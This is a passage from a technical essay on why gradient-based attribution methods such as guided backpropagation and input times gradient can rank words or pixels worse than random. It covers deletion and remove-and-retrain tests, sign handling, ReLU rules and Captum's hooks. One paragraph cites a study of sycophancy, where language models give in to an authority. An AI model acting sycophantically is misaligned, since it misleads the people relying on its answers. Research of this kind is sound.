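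A consistent sign error could come from the choice of output to explain. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares attributions for the score of the top class with attributions for the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss falls when p rises, so explaining the loss instead of p changes the sign of every signed score and reverses the ranking. L2 scores rank the words identically in both cases. Atanasova and colleagues explained the correct class, so a simple reversal probably didn't cause their results.

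A less obvious version of this problem arises when the scores explain a raw class score, or logit, instead of a probability. Suppose a word raises the logit of "positive" by 2 and the logit of "negative" by 5. Its signed score for the "positive" logit is above zero, although the word makes the network less likely to answer "positive". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* notes that probabilities, unlike logits, contain information about relative importance for a class, and that nobody appeared to have measured the effect of this choice.

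The text experiments support some consistent effect, because guided backpropagation's shortfall against random scores on tweets hardly varied over five trainings of the network. Accidental signs would have made it vary widely. The experiments fit less well with the idea that important words were ranked last. If they were, the deletion test would mask them last and should also have come out worse than random, but for guided backpropagation on that network it came out better.

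### Removing pixels and retraining

The best-known evidence about signs comes from images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) wanted a deletion test that didn't depend on how a network reacts to damaged pictures. In an ordinary deletion test, accuracy may fall because the important pixels are gone or only because the network has never seen images with holes in them. To show the difference, they removed 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet images, and accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

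They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the informative features last. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell fairly quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone, which is correct because those 12 features were uninformative.

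Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, works as follows:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare with a network trained after random removal. A good method should leave a lower accuracy.

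Hooker and colleagues used the ResNet-50 network on three datasets (ImageNet, the food photographs of Food 101 and the bird photographs of Birdsnap) and trained five networks for each condition. Input times gradient was not among the methods, but guided backpropagation and the plain gradient were. These are the accuracies on Birdsnap, where a network trained on intact images gets 66.65%:

| Ranking | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
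|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.11 | 55.65 | 51.10 | 46.45 | 38.12 |
| Plain gradient | 62.12 | 61.82 | 58.29 | 58.91 | 56.08 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58.47 | 57.64 | 55.47 | 57.28 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on guided backpropagation | 38.80 | 24.09 | 16.54 | 10.11 | 5.21 |

Removing the 90% of pixels that guided backpropagation ranks highest leaves accuracy more than 21 points higher than removing 90% at random. SmoothGrad-Squared scores the image 15 times with random noise added, squares the scores and averages them. Removing the pixels it ranks highest leaves a model almost nothing to learn from.

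According to the paper's text, the three basic methods (the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) do worse than random at all thresholds, but its table contains exceptions. With 10% removed, guided backpropagation beats random on Birdsnap (58.47 against 60.11) and narrowly on Food 101 (80.06 against 80.66).

The guided backpropagation row is also odd because accuracy rises from 55.47 to 59.76 as the share of removed pixels grows from 50% to 90%. The signs of the scores would explain this. Guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients at the ReLUs, but the weights between the pixels and the first ReLUs can be negative, so pixels can still get negative scores. Removing the highest-scored 90% leaves the pixels with the most negative scores. If a large negative score also marks an important pixel, the remaining tenth of the image contains a lot of information.

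Hooker and colleagues ran the opposite test too, keeping the highest-scored pixels and removing the rest. Putting the two together shows how much a network can learn from each end of a ranking:

| Ranking | Birdsnap, highest tenth kept | Birdsnap, lowest tenth kept | Food 101, highest tenth kept | Food 101, lowest tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| Plain gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 | 78.82 | 78.36 |
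| Guided backpropagation | 62.59 | 59.76 | 77.31 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on guided backpropagation | 49.32 | 5.21 | 68.10 | 24.95 |

For both signed methods, the lowest tenth is nearly as useful as the highest, and either is far more useful than a random tenth. This matches the coin-flip pattern in the six-word example, where strong inputs appear at both ends of the ranking. When the scores are squared, the highest tenth is more useful than the lowest. So in these data, the size of a signed score helps locate the information, but its sign is of very little help.

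Hooker and colleagues also tested squaring alone, which ranks pixels exactly as taking the absolute value does. It moved all three basic methods from worse than random to slightly better. They conclude that a negative signal may be just as important as a positive one. For guided backpropagation with 90% of pixels removed, they report a gain of 8.43 points without naming the dataset. The figure fits ImageNet, where it would lower the accuracy from 70.38% to about 62%, just under the 63.53% for random removal. On Birdsnap, a gain of that size would still leave guided backpropagation much worse than random.

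Signs therefore explain why these scores do worse than random ones, but not most of the gap between them and SmoothGrad-Squared. Averaging alone doesn't explain that gap either. Plain SmoothGrad averages the 15 noisy maps without squaring them. For the plain gradient on Birdsnap, accuracy is still 65.02% after it removes 90% of the pixels, compared with 12.40% when each map is squared first. Hooker and colleagues did not know why squaring and averaging work so well together, but they observed that the combination tends to remove whole objects, while the basic methods remove pixels scattered over the image.

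### The dispute over retraining

One objection is that the retrained network isn't the one the scores were meant to explain. If a photograph contains the same information in several places, the new network can learn to use whichever copy is left, even if the old one relied on the copy that was removed. Hooker and colleagues accept both limits, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy as a sudden drop at some point. But this makes a fall in accuracy easier to interpret than the absence of one, and the basic methods failed because they didn't produce a fall.

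Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, repeated the test on Birdsnap and the small images of CIFAR-10, and included input times gradient. Removing the top pixels according to input times gradient or the plain gradient left the main object visible, and the retrained network could still recognise it. Guided backpropagation mostly removed edges, with much the same result. The methods that did best gave smooth maps that covered whole features, so removing the top pixels left no fragments for the retrained network to use.

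A more damaging objection is that the holes themselves can contain information about the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, the test removes it, and the new network can still get the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good method gets a bad result. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, then measure the effect on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white patterns showing which pixels a method had selected. For variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for the full images.

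Masks that follow the object, unlike random masks, can reveal its class, so the comparison with random removal is biased against any method that produces them. Some of the gap that Hooker and colleagues found must come from this bias. The information in the masks also weakens the comparison of the two ends of the ranking, since a network could learn from the outline of the lowest tenth as well as from its colours.

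To remedy this, Rong and colleagues' version of the test, called remove-and-debias (ROAD), fills each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, so that the network can hardly detect where the holes are. They ranked eight methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 when the holes were filled with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, which cut the computing time by about 99%.

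Under ROAD, basic guided backpropagation still did badly in both removal orders, while its squared and smoothed version was among the best, which agrees with the explanation from signs. The results for SmoothGrad on integrated gradients do not fit it. This method averages without squaring, yet when the most important pixels were removed first, changing how removed pixels were filled in moved it from last to first among the four variants of integrated gradients compared most closely. Its poor result therefore came from the test, not from signs.

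*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another way to avoid the leak, a variant called Eval-X. Eval-X trains the new network on images with half their pixels masked at random, so the network cannot learn to associate a mask's shape with a class.

The most recent correction concerns the methods that ranked best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. A retrained network reached 61.95% accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed one by one, but only 5.33% with a single random rectangle covering 90% of the picture removed. Neither mask contains any information about a network, yet the rectangle would look like a superb explanation by this test. The 5.33% is close to the 5.21% that SmoothGrad-Squared on guided backpropagation got on Birdsnap, although the datasets and training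 differ.

They then blurred the attribution maps of several methods before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. Across methods, the smoothness of the masks alone predicted most of the variation in accuracy (R² between 0.82 and 0.95). They also proved with a two-pixel example that a map with no information about the network can beat a map that has some. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first pixel. A rule that always removes the first pixel gets a perfect result without using any network.

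This may also explain part of the gain from squaring. Positive and negative gradients often lie next to each other along an edge, so removing the pixels with the highest signed scores leaves a speckled pattern of holes. Squaring puts both at the top of the ranking and makes the holes more continuous, which improves the test result whether or not the pixels matter.

Leaking masks make the basic methods look worse against random scores, and the preference for solid holes makes SmoothGrad-Squared look better. Hooker and colleagues were probably right about the direction of the effect of signs, but its size is uncertain. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls remove-and-retrain one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the unfamiliarity of damaged inputs.

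### When the sign is worth keeping

Signs separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Taking absolute values everywhere would remove this distinction, which can affect the result of a test. For example, if a review calls a film "dull" but "beautifully shot", both phrases matter to a classifier, but only "dull" supports the label "negative". An annotator who marks evidence for that label will leave out "beautifully shot".

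In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) showed that if a function is additive, meaning each input contributes a fixed amount whatever the others are, the best order for a deletion test is by signed contribution, from largest to smallest, because this makes the output fall fastest. In the example below, three words contribute +3, +1 and −2 to an output of 2. The last column shows, for each order, how far the output lies under a straight line from 2 to 0, summed over the deletions.

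| Order of deletion | Output after each deletion | Total distance below the line |
|---|---|---|
| By signed contribution (+3, +1, −2) | −1, −2, 0 | 5 |
| By absolute contribution (+3, −2, +1) | −1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| By contribution with every sign wrong (−2, +1, +3) | 4, 3, 0 | −5 |
| Random, on average | 1.33, 0.67, 0 | 0 |

In the deletion test, scores with correct signs do better than their absolute values, and scores with wrong signs do worse than random scores. Choosing signs by coin flip would give an average result of 0, because each word would land, on average, in the middle of the order. The deletion test penalizes coin-flip signs more than average precision does, since under average precision they still beat random scores.

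Recent experiments have given mixed results on whether to keep the sign. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) compared leaving negative scores as they are, setting them to zero, and taking absolute values. The best choice varied from method to method, and for integrated gradients it was taking absolute values.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a form of integrated gradients for images and tests a variant in which influences of opposite sign cancel along the path. The variant did worse in every deletion comparison, by a factor of up to 2.1, but its maps overlapped better with the object on every network. Cancellation made these explanations less faithful, though closer to what a person would pick out. The reverse happened to averaged guided backpropagation on the convolutional text classifier.

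Absolute values can also promote the wrong words. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) examined integrated-gradients scores for 2.44 million tokens in prompts designed to test whether language models give in to an authority. About half of the scores were negative, and the largest negative ones belonged overwhelmingly to punctuation, formatting and words like "the" and "of". Taking absolute values would rank commas at the top, where no annotator would put them. For this method and these models, the tokens at the bottom of the signed ranking were mostly not words a person would call evidence.

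Madsen and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running signed and absolute versions of the same scores through the same deletion test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with half of each training batch intact and a random share of the words masked in the other half. This prepared the model for texts with missing words, so they did not retrain it after each removal. They then masked the highest-scored words step by step, recomputed the scores after each step, and measured the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. A positive number means that the method beat random.

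Their input times gradient treats each word as one entry in a list of the whole vocabulary, and the derivative with respect to that entry is the dot product e · g. The signed version therefore ranks words the same way the mean reduction does. The absolute version, |e · g|, discards the sign, but positive and negative terms within a word's dot product can still cancel. The table covers two datasets, SST2 (film-review sentences labelled by sentiment) and bAbI-2 (artificial stories with questions).

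| Method | SST2, signed | SST2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |

Signed input times gradient does worse than random on SST2 (95% confidence interval −5.3 to −2.2), on sentence pairs that may be paraphrases (−2.9), and on long film reviews (−3.2). In all three cases, its absolute value, |e · g|, beats random. This is the clearest evidence that the treatment of signs alone can make input times gradient do worse than random. It also counts against the idea that averaging smooths the information away, since |e · g| involves just as much cancellation and still beats random. Cancellation may still cause some loss, because the L2 norm of the gradient does even better on SST2 (12.2), but that method also leaves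 out the multiplication by the input.

The other two methods do much better with signed scores. Leave-one-out, which is occlusion with a mask in place of zeros, does three times as well on SST2 with signed scores as with absolute ones. Part of this lead comes from separating the words that support the correct label from those that oppose it, which absolute scores cannot do. When only the supporting words are masked, the opposing words push the classifier to the wrong answer, and it performs worse than if every word were masked. Madsen and colleagues let the reader decide whether the comparison is fair.

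They call the poor result for input times gradient surprising, since integrated gradients also multiplies by the input and does far better. Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and input times gradient were given the same test on the same networks and texts, and each signed ranking put negative words last. Ranking those words last helps the first two methods so much that it can't be the only cause of the poor result. Negative scores from those two methods tend to belong to words that count against the label. On the datasets where input times gradient does worse than random, its signs seem to be wrong more often than right.

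## The explanation from the altered ReLU rule in guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation discards every negative gradient that reaches a ReLU. Dropping the negative parts of a sum can turn a negative total into a positive one, so this rule may give some scores the wrong sign. It can't explain the results for input times gradient, which uses the ordinary derivative. But it could still explain a lot, because all the clear cases of below-random agreement with annotators in the text experiments are labeled guided backpropagation.

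### One ReLU, three rules

Guided backpropagation combines the plain gradient's rule with the deconvolutional network's. The table shows what each method passes down in the four possible cases, where z is again the input to the ReLU and R is the gradient arriving from above.

| z | R | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
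| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only where z is positive and R is negative, meaning that the unit is active and pushes the output down. Deconvolution makes the same change and also sends a signal back through units that were off.

A network with one input and two units is enough to reverse a sign:

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x)

The function f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x) equals −x for every positive x, so its derivative there is −1. At x = 1, the units output 2 and 3, and f = −1. In the backward pass, the 2x unit receives a gradient of +1 and contributes 1 × 2 = 2 to the score of x. The 3x unit receives −1. Ordinary backpropagation passes this on too, which adds −1 × 3 = −3 and gives the correct total of −1. Guided backpropagation blocks it because it is negative, so the total is +2, which is the slope of ReLU(2x) alone rather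 than of f.

A second class with output −f has a true derivative of +1, but guided backpropagation gives +3 because it now blocks the 2x unit. So x gets a positive score for both classes, although increasing x lowers the first output and raises the second. With a single layer of ReLUs, subtracting the second guided score from the first recovers the plain gradient of f (2 − 3 = −1). In deeper networks the blocking happens at every layer, and this subtraction no longer recovers the gradient.

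The error can also go the other way. Consider f(x) = ReLU(5 − 2x) − ReLU(5 − 3x), again at x = 1. Raising x lowers both units, but it lowers the second faster, so the output rises and the derivative is +1. Guided backpropagation leaves out the subtracted unit and returns −2. An input that supports a class by reducing the evidence against it can therefore rank at the bottom. If annotators tended to mark such inputs, MAP would fall below chance.

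### Recovering the image

These examples show that the rule can fail, but not what it does in a network with thousands of units. Nie and colleagues worked this out for a simple image network with random weights and found that guided backpropagation roughly reproduces the input image.

Their network has one convolutional layer with ReLUs and then a layer that computes the class scores:

S_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ V_ijk · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

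The yⱼ are small patches of the image, the wᵢ are N filters that the network applies to every patch, and V_ijk is the weight that filter i at patch j has for class k. All the weights come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. For patch j, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that respond to the patch, each multiplied by V_ijk if that is positive and by zero otherwise. If N is large, the average over filters is close to its expected value, which splits into two factors because V and w are independent:

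- The average of V with its negative values set to zero is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c. It is positive and the same for every class.
- The average of the filters that respond to the patch points along the patch itself. A filter responds if its dot product with the patch is positive. Among those filters, the components at right angles to the patch are as often negative as positive and cancel, while the components along it are all positive.

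The sum for each patch is therefore a scaled copy of the patch, and the patches together make up the image. The class has dropped out. In the plain gradient, the first factor is the average of V itself, which is zero. No picture survives the averaging, and Nie and colleagues prove that the result is random noise. (Strictly, every patch comes back with the same length, so the recovered picture has a more even contrast than the original.)

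The proof requires "sufficiently many" filters, and the number grows in proportion to the size of a filter. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, which have 27 numbers each, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The effect is specific to convolutional networks because each unit in a fully connected network takes the whole image as input, which is 150,528 numbers for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation returned only noise from such a network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the result was worse than that from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

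They then relaxed the assumptions. Adding layers changes little, because the gradients reaching the lowest ReLUs of a random network still look like independent draws around zero. Max-pooling doesn't change the result for guided backpropagation, but it makes deconvolution recover the image too, because pooling mostly selects active units.

No theorem shows that guided backpropagation ignores the class in trained networks, but there is an argument that it does. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and the ReLUs filter out patches without them, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. For the picture not to depend on the class, the parts recovered through different units in the first fully connected layer must also be nearly the same. Then any combination of them with non-negative weights gives nearly the same picture after rescaling. Nie and colleagues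 support this by showing that the weights into two randomly chosen units of VGG-16, a standard image network, have similar histograms. This is the weakest step in the argument, because similar histograms don't show that the weights are arranged similarly.

The experiments on VGG-16 are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random, computed a map for each, and measured the distance between the maps. On average, the distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution, whether or not the network was trained. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient's map a great deal but hardly affected the guided map. The last, fully connected layers also made almost no difference to the guided maps,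 even when those layers had random weights.

They conclude that the plain gradient is class-sensitive and highlights the pixels that matter to the decision. Only the first claim follows. By their own theorem, the plain gradient in an untrained network is noise, yet it still changed a lot from class to class, so a large change does not show that a map is right. A small change is more informative, because two nearly identical maps cannot show what favours one class over the other.

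### Chains of non-negative matrices

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that send something other than the true gradient back through the network. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) tested eight families of these methods and found that all but one gave explanations that didn't depend on the later layers. Since the last layer decides between the classes, such explanations can't account for the network's decision.

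For some of these methods, the reason is mathematical. Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all start with "relevance" at the chosen class and pass it down layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. Each layer then acts as a matrix with no negative entries, and the explanation is a product of these matrices applied to the starting vector.

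Suppose every layer has two units and uses the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). Class A starts with all its relevance on one unit, and class B with all of it on the other.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
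| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, nobody could tell from the relevance which class it explains. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of the matrices approaches a rank-one matrix c·γᵀ, unless the limit of the sequence of matrices has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Applying c·γᵀ to any vector v gives (γ · v)·c, so v affects only the scale of the result, not its direction. The columns of the product lie inside a cone, and every further non-negative matrix narrows it. Convolutions slow this convergence because each unit mixes only with its neighbours, but they don't prevent it. On VGG-16, the LRP explanations of "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for one photograph were nearly identical.

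Guided backpropagation produces the same symptom, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. It sets negative gradients to zero at the ReLUs and then multiplies by the ordinary weights, some of which are negative. The backward pass also stops being linear, because the incoming gradient determines what the rule blocks. Sixt and colleagues call this a different failure and cite the analysis by Nie and colleagues, which their own results support.

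The matrices for input times gradient don't converge to rank one. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the method is the same as the basic version of LRP, which keeps negative contributions. DeepLIFT, the one method that passed, also lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. They conclude that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence, which is also an argument against discarding it at each ReLU.

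### Alignment with the input

The two theories cover different methods that give very similar pictures, which suggests a common cause. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose one in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They measure alignment as the cosine between the map and the input, treating both as vectors. They define a class of rules that drop some terms in the backward pass, which raises the dot product between the signal and the activations at that layer. This class includes guided backpropagation, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad, which keeps only the largest contributions.

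In a network without biases, the dot product between a layer's activations and the gradient at that layer is the sum, over the active units in the layer above, of each unit's activation times the gradient R that reaches it. The activations are positive, so a term is negative only if R is. Guided backpropagation removes the negative terms, so the sum can only rise. In the example with ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x), the product of input and score goes from −1 to +2.

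Applying the altered ReLU rule at every layer ensures that the dot product of input and map is never negative for any class, in trained networks as well as those with random weights. With the plain gradient, this dot product equals the class score, which may be negative. So on balance, guided scores have the same sign as the input values, whichever class we explain. For a pixel, that sign shows whether it is brighter or darker than average, but for a word vector it has no meaning.

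Zheng and colleagues also prove a version of the image-recovery theorem that covers the whole class of rules and requires only that the random weights have mean zero and favour no direction. The theorem of Nie and colleagues is a special case. The two groups differ more over what the recovered image means. Nie and colleagues regard it as unrelated to the network's decision, whereas Zheng and colleagues regard it as the part of the input that the network used. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is why such methods often do well when a test masks the highest-scored pixels.

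The two readings are partly compatible. A pixel whose signal the ReLUs block has no influence on the output, so a map of what got through narrows down what the network could have used. But the map is much the same for every class, and it doesn't show whether a pixel counted for or against the decision. This may not reduce plausibility much, because annotators mark the striking parts of a text or picture, and a network probably reacts to many of them whatever the class. A class-blind map should then score somewhat above random, not below.

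### The effect on the image results

Image recovery could explain why the highest and lowest tenths of the guided backpropagation ranking were about equally useful to a new network in the remove-and-retrain experiments by Hooker and colleagues. If guided scores follow the input's signs around edges, the bright side of an edge gets high scores and the dark side gets low ones. Both sides contain information about the shape, so the two tenths should be about equally useful.

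The plain gradient, which can serve as a control because it leaves the ReLU rule unaltered, shows the same pattern. Removing the top 90% of pixels from the Birdsnap images left accuracy about 22 points above the random result for guided backpropagation and 18 points above it for the plain gradient, so the altered rule accounts for at most 4 of the 22 points. On Food 101, the gap was about 7 points for guided backpropagation and 10 for the plain gradient, so the altered rule helped there. Most of the shortfall on images must come from something the two methods share, such as the treatment of signs or the test itself.

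### What the theory predicts for text

The convolutional text network (CNN) that Atanasova and colleagues tested looks like a good match for the theory. It has an embedding layer, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, max-pooling and a final linear layer. The patches are windows of neighbouring words. If the image-recovery theorem applied, the guided gradient for each word would resemble the word's own embedding. The mean reduction would then rank words by the average of their embedding's coordinates, and the L2 reduction would rank them by the embedding's length. Both values are largely fixed for each word in the vocabulary, so the rankings would hardly depend on what the text is about.

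The CNN has far fewer filters than the theorem requires, though. On e-SNLI, each filter covers four to seven words of 300 numbers each, so it has between 1,200 and 2,100 weights, compared with 27 for a 3 × 3 pixel filter. The bound is about a thousand filters for 3 × 3 pixels and would be tens of thousands here, but the CNN had 300 for each width on e-SNLI and 50 on film reviews and tweets. The weights were also trained, so even a much larger network would not meet the theorem's conditions.

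This CNN has only one layer of ReLUs, and the gradient that reaches each unit is its weight in the final layer for the class being explained. Guided backpropagation therefore drops every filter with a negative weight for that class. These filters mostly detect patterns that favour other classes. Without them, a word that counts against the correct label should get a smaller gradient, and annotators rarely mark such words. Words that help the class by reducing the output of a negatively weighted filter would lose that part of their score, but overall it is hard to see why the rule would make the marked words rank below chance.

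### Whether the rule ran at all

The results for guided backpropagation with the L2 reduction don't show any effect of the altered ReLU rule. The table gives the area under the deletion curve to more digits than before, and lower is better.

| Network | Dataset | Plain gradient, L2 | Guided backprop., L2 | Plain gradient, mean | Guided backprop., mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | e-SNLI | 34.16 | 34.16 | 34.26 | 47.68 |
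| CNN | Film reviews | 49.04 | 49.80 | 49.61 | 67.03 |
| CNN | Tweets | 35.67 | 35.60 | 35.70 | 44.93 |
| LSTM | e-SNLI | 38.26 | 38.17 | 38.29 | 44.48 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | 36.22 | 35.87 | 35.98 | 46.00 |
| LSTM | Tweets | 37.23 | 37.21 | 37.20 | 43.72 |
| BERT | e-SNLI | 38.01 | 38.01 | 37.98 | 53.43 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 49.05 | 49.47 | 49.32 | 67.68 |
| BERT | Tweets | 39.29 | 39.26 | 39.20 | 57.56 |

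Three of the four columns are nearly the same on every row, and only averaged guided backpropagation stands apart.

The L2 columns match for BERT because BERT has no ReLUs. It uses GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, so a rule that alters only ReLUs changes nothing. The recurrent layers of an LSTM have no ReLUs either, since they use sigmoid and tanh functions. Atanasova and colleagues put three linear layers on top and mention no ReLUs between them. Guided backpropagation was then the same as the plain gradient on both networks. This probably applies to the later comparison by Dhaini and colleagues too, because XLM-RoBERTa also uses GELU.

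The CNN does have ReLUs, and reducing each word's gradient to its L2 norm could not have hidden the rule's effect. Suppose one filter gives word A a gradient of (2, 0), and a filter with a negative final weight adds (0, −3). Word B gets (2, 2) from filters with positive weights. The plain gradient has an L2 norm of 3.61 for A and 2.83 for B, so A ranks first. Guided backpropagation removes the (0, −3), so A's norm falls to 2 and B ranks first. Yet on e-SNLI the two methods have the same area to two decimals and the same standard deviation over five networks, 1.81. On film reviews and tweets the areas differ by 0.76 and 0.07. In BERT, where the rule cannot have been applied, the differences are 0.42 and 0.03, so something random in the calculation probably produces differences of this size. Dropout, which switches units off at random, is one candidate if it was still active.

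A detail of the software could explain how this happened. In PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, programmers can write a ReLU as a component of the network or as a direct function call, and the outputs are identical. To run guided backpropagation, Captum attaches the altered rule to each component that is a ReLU. It misses ReLUs written as function calls, and according to the documentation, it will then not override the gradients properly. Captum gives no error when this happens. It displays a message that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations whether or not it finds any, and if it finds none, it returns the ordinary gradient with its signs.

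Atanasova and colleagues very likely used Captum. They describe guided backpropagation as overwriting the gradients of ReLU functions "so that only non-negative gradients are backpropagated", the same wording as in Captum's documentation. If their CNN called ReLU as a function, and the 2020 version of Captum behaved like the current one, the altered rule never ran on any of the three networks.

The same assumption helps with the other columns of the table. The absolute values that Captum returns by default for the plain gradient don't extend to guided backpropagation, which keeps its signs. If Atanasova and colleagues kept this default, all four columns come from one set of derivatives:

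| Column | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 | L2 norm of the gradient |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | L2 norm of the same gradient |
| Plain gradient, mean | mean of the gradient's absolute values |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | mean of the gradient with its signs |

The first three measure the size of the gradient in slightly different ways, so they should rank words almost identically. Only the last keeps the signs. The results fit this pattern. All of this is inferred from the published numbers. The case that the rule had nothing to act on is strong for BERT and fairly strong for the LSTM. For the CNN, it depends on how closely the two L2 columns match. Checking the study's public code would settle both the CNN case and the question about absolute values.

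If the altered ReLU rule did not run, as inferred, the four below-random results for guided backpropagation on text come from averaging the signed plain gradient. The difference on e-SNLI with the CNN, where guided backpropagation has a MAP of 0.269 and the plain gradient 0.600, would then be due only to keeping the signs in the average. Even if the rule did run on the CNN, it cannot explain the shortfall on tweets with the LSTM unless that network had ReLUs that the paper doesn't mention.

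The word vectors may explain why the signs were wrong so consistently over five trainings. Atanasova and colleagues started the embeddings of both the CNN and the LSTM from GloVe, a published set of pre-trained word vectors, so for a given dataset all the networks of one kind began with the same axes. In GloVe, the direction that the mean measures, in which every coordinate rises together, might be related to something like how common a word is. A network trained on sentiment could then learn to respond to that direction in the same way each time. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the fact that BERT, which has its own embeddings, never fell below random on agreement with annotators.

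## The explanation from deep networks: input times gradient stops measuring contribution

In the deletion test by Madsen and colleagues, signed input times gradient did worse than random scores on film-review sentences, while integrated gradients did far better. Neither the treatment of signs nor the altered ReLU rule explains these results. The two methods differ in where they measure the slope. Integrated gradients averages it along a path from an empty input to the real one, while input times gradient takes it only at the real input. In a linear model this makes no difference, because the slope is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the slope at the real input can have little to do with how much the output changed along the path.

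### Saturation

One input and one ReLU are enough to show the problem:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

| x | Output | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the input contributed 1. But at x = 2 the ReLU receives −1 and is off, so both the gradient and the product are zero. The output has saturated, meaning that increasing x further does not change it. The sum rule that Kindermans and colleagues proved still holds, but the constant 1 at the front accounts for the whole sum.

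The function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is like a sentiment classifier applied to a film review that contains both "dull" and "endless", where either word alone is enough to classify the review as negative. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are zero, so input times gradient gives each word a score of zero. Occlusion does too, because removing one word doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients gives each word 0.5.

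Saturation could push a ranking below chance even if no score has the wrong sign. Suppose the two marked words in the earlier six-word text are saturated and score zero, while the other four have small effects. If those four scores are all positive, the marked words rank last and the average precision is 0.267. If two are positive and two are negative, the marked words rank in the middle and the average precision is 0.417. Random rankings average 0.527.

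Saturation probably doesn't explain the results of Atanasova and colleagues' text experiments. It shrinks every coordinate of a word's gradient, so the L2 reduction could not have corrected the ranking. Yet the L2 versions ranked the marked words above chance in all nine combinations of network and dataset.

Explaining a probability instead of a raw class score adds another step that saturates. With two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to the difference between the class scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. This factor shrinks every word's score in a text equally, so the order of the words stays the same, but with more classes it can change. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) explain raw scores in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, partly because the gradient of the probability vanishes for confident predictions.

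### Layer normalisation

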